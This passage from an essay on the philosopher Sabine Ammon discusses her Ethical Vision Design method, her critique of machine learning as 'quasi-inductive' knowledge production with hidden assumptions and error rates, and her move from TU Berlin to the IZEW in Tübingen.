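In the same booklet, Peter Remmers, a philosopher at TU Berlin, wrote about the lab's approach to robots and worried about lip service to ethics. He remarked that everyone wants technology to be "ethical" somehow, if only because anything else is bad for its reputation, so ethical standards mean little until somebody translates them into the design.

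Ammon's method offers some protection against this. Her ethicists work inside the project, and the sequence includes a test that a design can fail. But she doesn't say what happens then. A company could analyse its visions carefully, find the flaw in the robot and still sell the robot. The test probably can't prevent that unless someone outside the team has the power to stop the project. Ammon calls Ethical Vision Design one building block in a larger set of measures, so she may expect laws or regulators to provide that power.

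### Machine learning, reliability and trust

The fire brigade in the story relied on a robot that had worked well before. In a talk in April 2019, Ammon discussed when people may rely on such systems. The talk became a chapter in *Wissenschaft in der Verlässlichkeitsfalle?* (2023), edited by Böschen, Nordmann and Reinhardt. She consulted the chapter's web sources in 2021, and her examples are the AI systems of that time, mainly programs that classify images or estimate quantities such as a planned building's energy use.

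The chapter's title puns on the word "artefact". By *Artefaktwissen* Ammon means knowledge that comes from technical processes and exists in artefacts. A *Wissensartefakt* is an artefact in the laboratory sense, an apparent finding produced by the procedure itself, like a speck on the lens that an astronomer mistakes for a star. She asks which of the two machine learning produces.

AI researchers have promised several times to automate the production of knowledge. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hoped that their General Problem Solver would simulate human thinking, which they regarded as problem-solving with a universal structure. But the program could handle only problems that someone had put into exact formulas. In the 1980s the builders of expert systems collected rules from specialists and had a computer draw conclusions from them. But much of what specialists know is hard to put into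 words, and it goes out of date. Some specialists were also unwilling to help build a machine that might replace them. Machine learning seemed to remove these obstacles, because it extracts patterns from large amounts of data by itself.

Ammon thinks this had a drawback. The older programs drew their conclusions by deductive logic, so anyone who accepted the premises could accept the result. People instead justify machine learning as a form of induction, as when a scientist infers a law of nature from many observations. Ammon calls it "quasi-inductive" at most. The data are not neutral observations, because people have classified them and devices have left traces in them. The patterns are only correlations, and there may be no law behind them.

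Her complaint about laws expects more of induction than it needs to provide. A baker who notices that she sells more rolls on Saturdays can plan for it without believing that a law of nature is responsible. Machine learning can be reliable in the same modest way if conditions don't change much. Her complaint about data is more serious, because a system that learns from distorted data will repeat the distortion.

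Ammon then traces where hidden assumptions enter. People often label the training data by hand, and developers choose a learning procedure largely by trial and error. The trained system then runs under new conditions, such as different light or a different camera. Developers may also adapt it to another task, such as recognising dogs instead of cats. Those who receive only the finished algorithm do not know what went into its original training.

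Each system also depends on a guiding hypothesis, which Ammon thinks receives far too little attention. A program that looks for cancer in tissue images relies on the reasonable assumption that diseased and healthy tissue look different. Other researchers had tried to identify homosexuals or criminals from portrait photographs. Ammon objects that although clothes and bearing may indicate a person's social milieu, and every photograph follows conventions, none of this supports valid conclusions about sexual orientation or criminal behaviour. She compares these projects to physiognomy, the old doctrine that faces reveal character. Such a program might still do well in tests, because the test photographs would follow the same conventions as its training photographs.

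Engineers cannot find mistakes in a trained system by reading its code, as they would with ordinary software, because the learned calculations are opaque. Instead, they hold back part of the data, test the system on it and count the errors. Ammon imagines an image-recognition program whose error rate falls from 30 to 3 per cent. That is impressive, but whether it is good enough depends on the use. A doctor also cannot tell from the error rate whether a particular result is among the 97 in 100 that are correct or the 3 that are wrong. She has to judge whether it is plausible, which takes experience and some idea of how the system learned.

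Ammon concludes that knowledge arises in what she calls human-machine cognition, and that artificial systems do not produce it automatically. In her account, the user and the system form a "milieu of reflection", as the designer, pencil and paper did in the earlier work on sketching.

I doubt that the argument from error rates can support this conclusion. A single thermometer reading can also be wrong, and a second thermometer can check it. A program that writes code and then runs it to see whether it works has tested an individual result with nobody present. Ammon adds in a note that even automated decisions need a wider context that makes sense of them. People may well have to provide that context to establish what a result means, but the argument from error rates was about whether the result is correct.

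Ammon is also cautious about calling the output of machine learning "knowledge", because people expect knowledge to be certain and lose trust when it is less certain than they expected. She wants to reserve the word for especially well-secured findings. Yet in the same chapter she holds, in keeping with her first book, that knowledge often develops gradually and comes in degrees of security. On that view, a well-tested result with a known error rate could count as weaker knowledge. The tension matters less in practice, because her main demand is that whoever passes on a result should also say how secure it is and which assumptions it depends on.

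She argues that this requires developers to build systems whose results users can interpret and explain, and users to know enough to do so. She would make the critical study of knowledge part of an engineer's education.

Ammon returned to the subject in September 2022 at the annual meeting of the Görres Society, whose theme was the optimisation of human beings. The DFG lists her talk as *Kognitive Optimierung durch KI?* ("Cognitive Optimisation through AI?"), with a subtitle describing it as a philosophical critique of algorithmic knowledge production. An article with the same main title followed in the *Philosophisches Jahrbuch*.

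### Tübingen

Ammon's professorship in Berlin ended in 2026, and the IZEW now lists her under the heading "Ethics of scientific and technological innovation". The centre had advertised a full professorship of that name in November 2024. It wanted someone with wide experience of working with natural scientists and civil society to study ethical questions in fields such as AI, human-machine interaction and sustainability (IZEW, *Professorship (W3) “Ethics of scientific and technological innovation”*, 2024). Eight applicants gave presentations over two days in May 2025 (IZEW, *Jahresrückblick 2025*).

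In September 2025 Ammon, still a member of TU Berlin, took part in a round table in Passau on integrating ethics into research and innovation. Mone Spindler, who leads a research group at the IZEW, organised it. Ammon's IZEW profile does not include the formal title or starting date of her post, or indicate whether it is the advertised chair. Older profiles, including one from St. Petersburg, still list her in Berlin.
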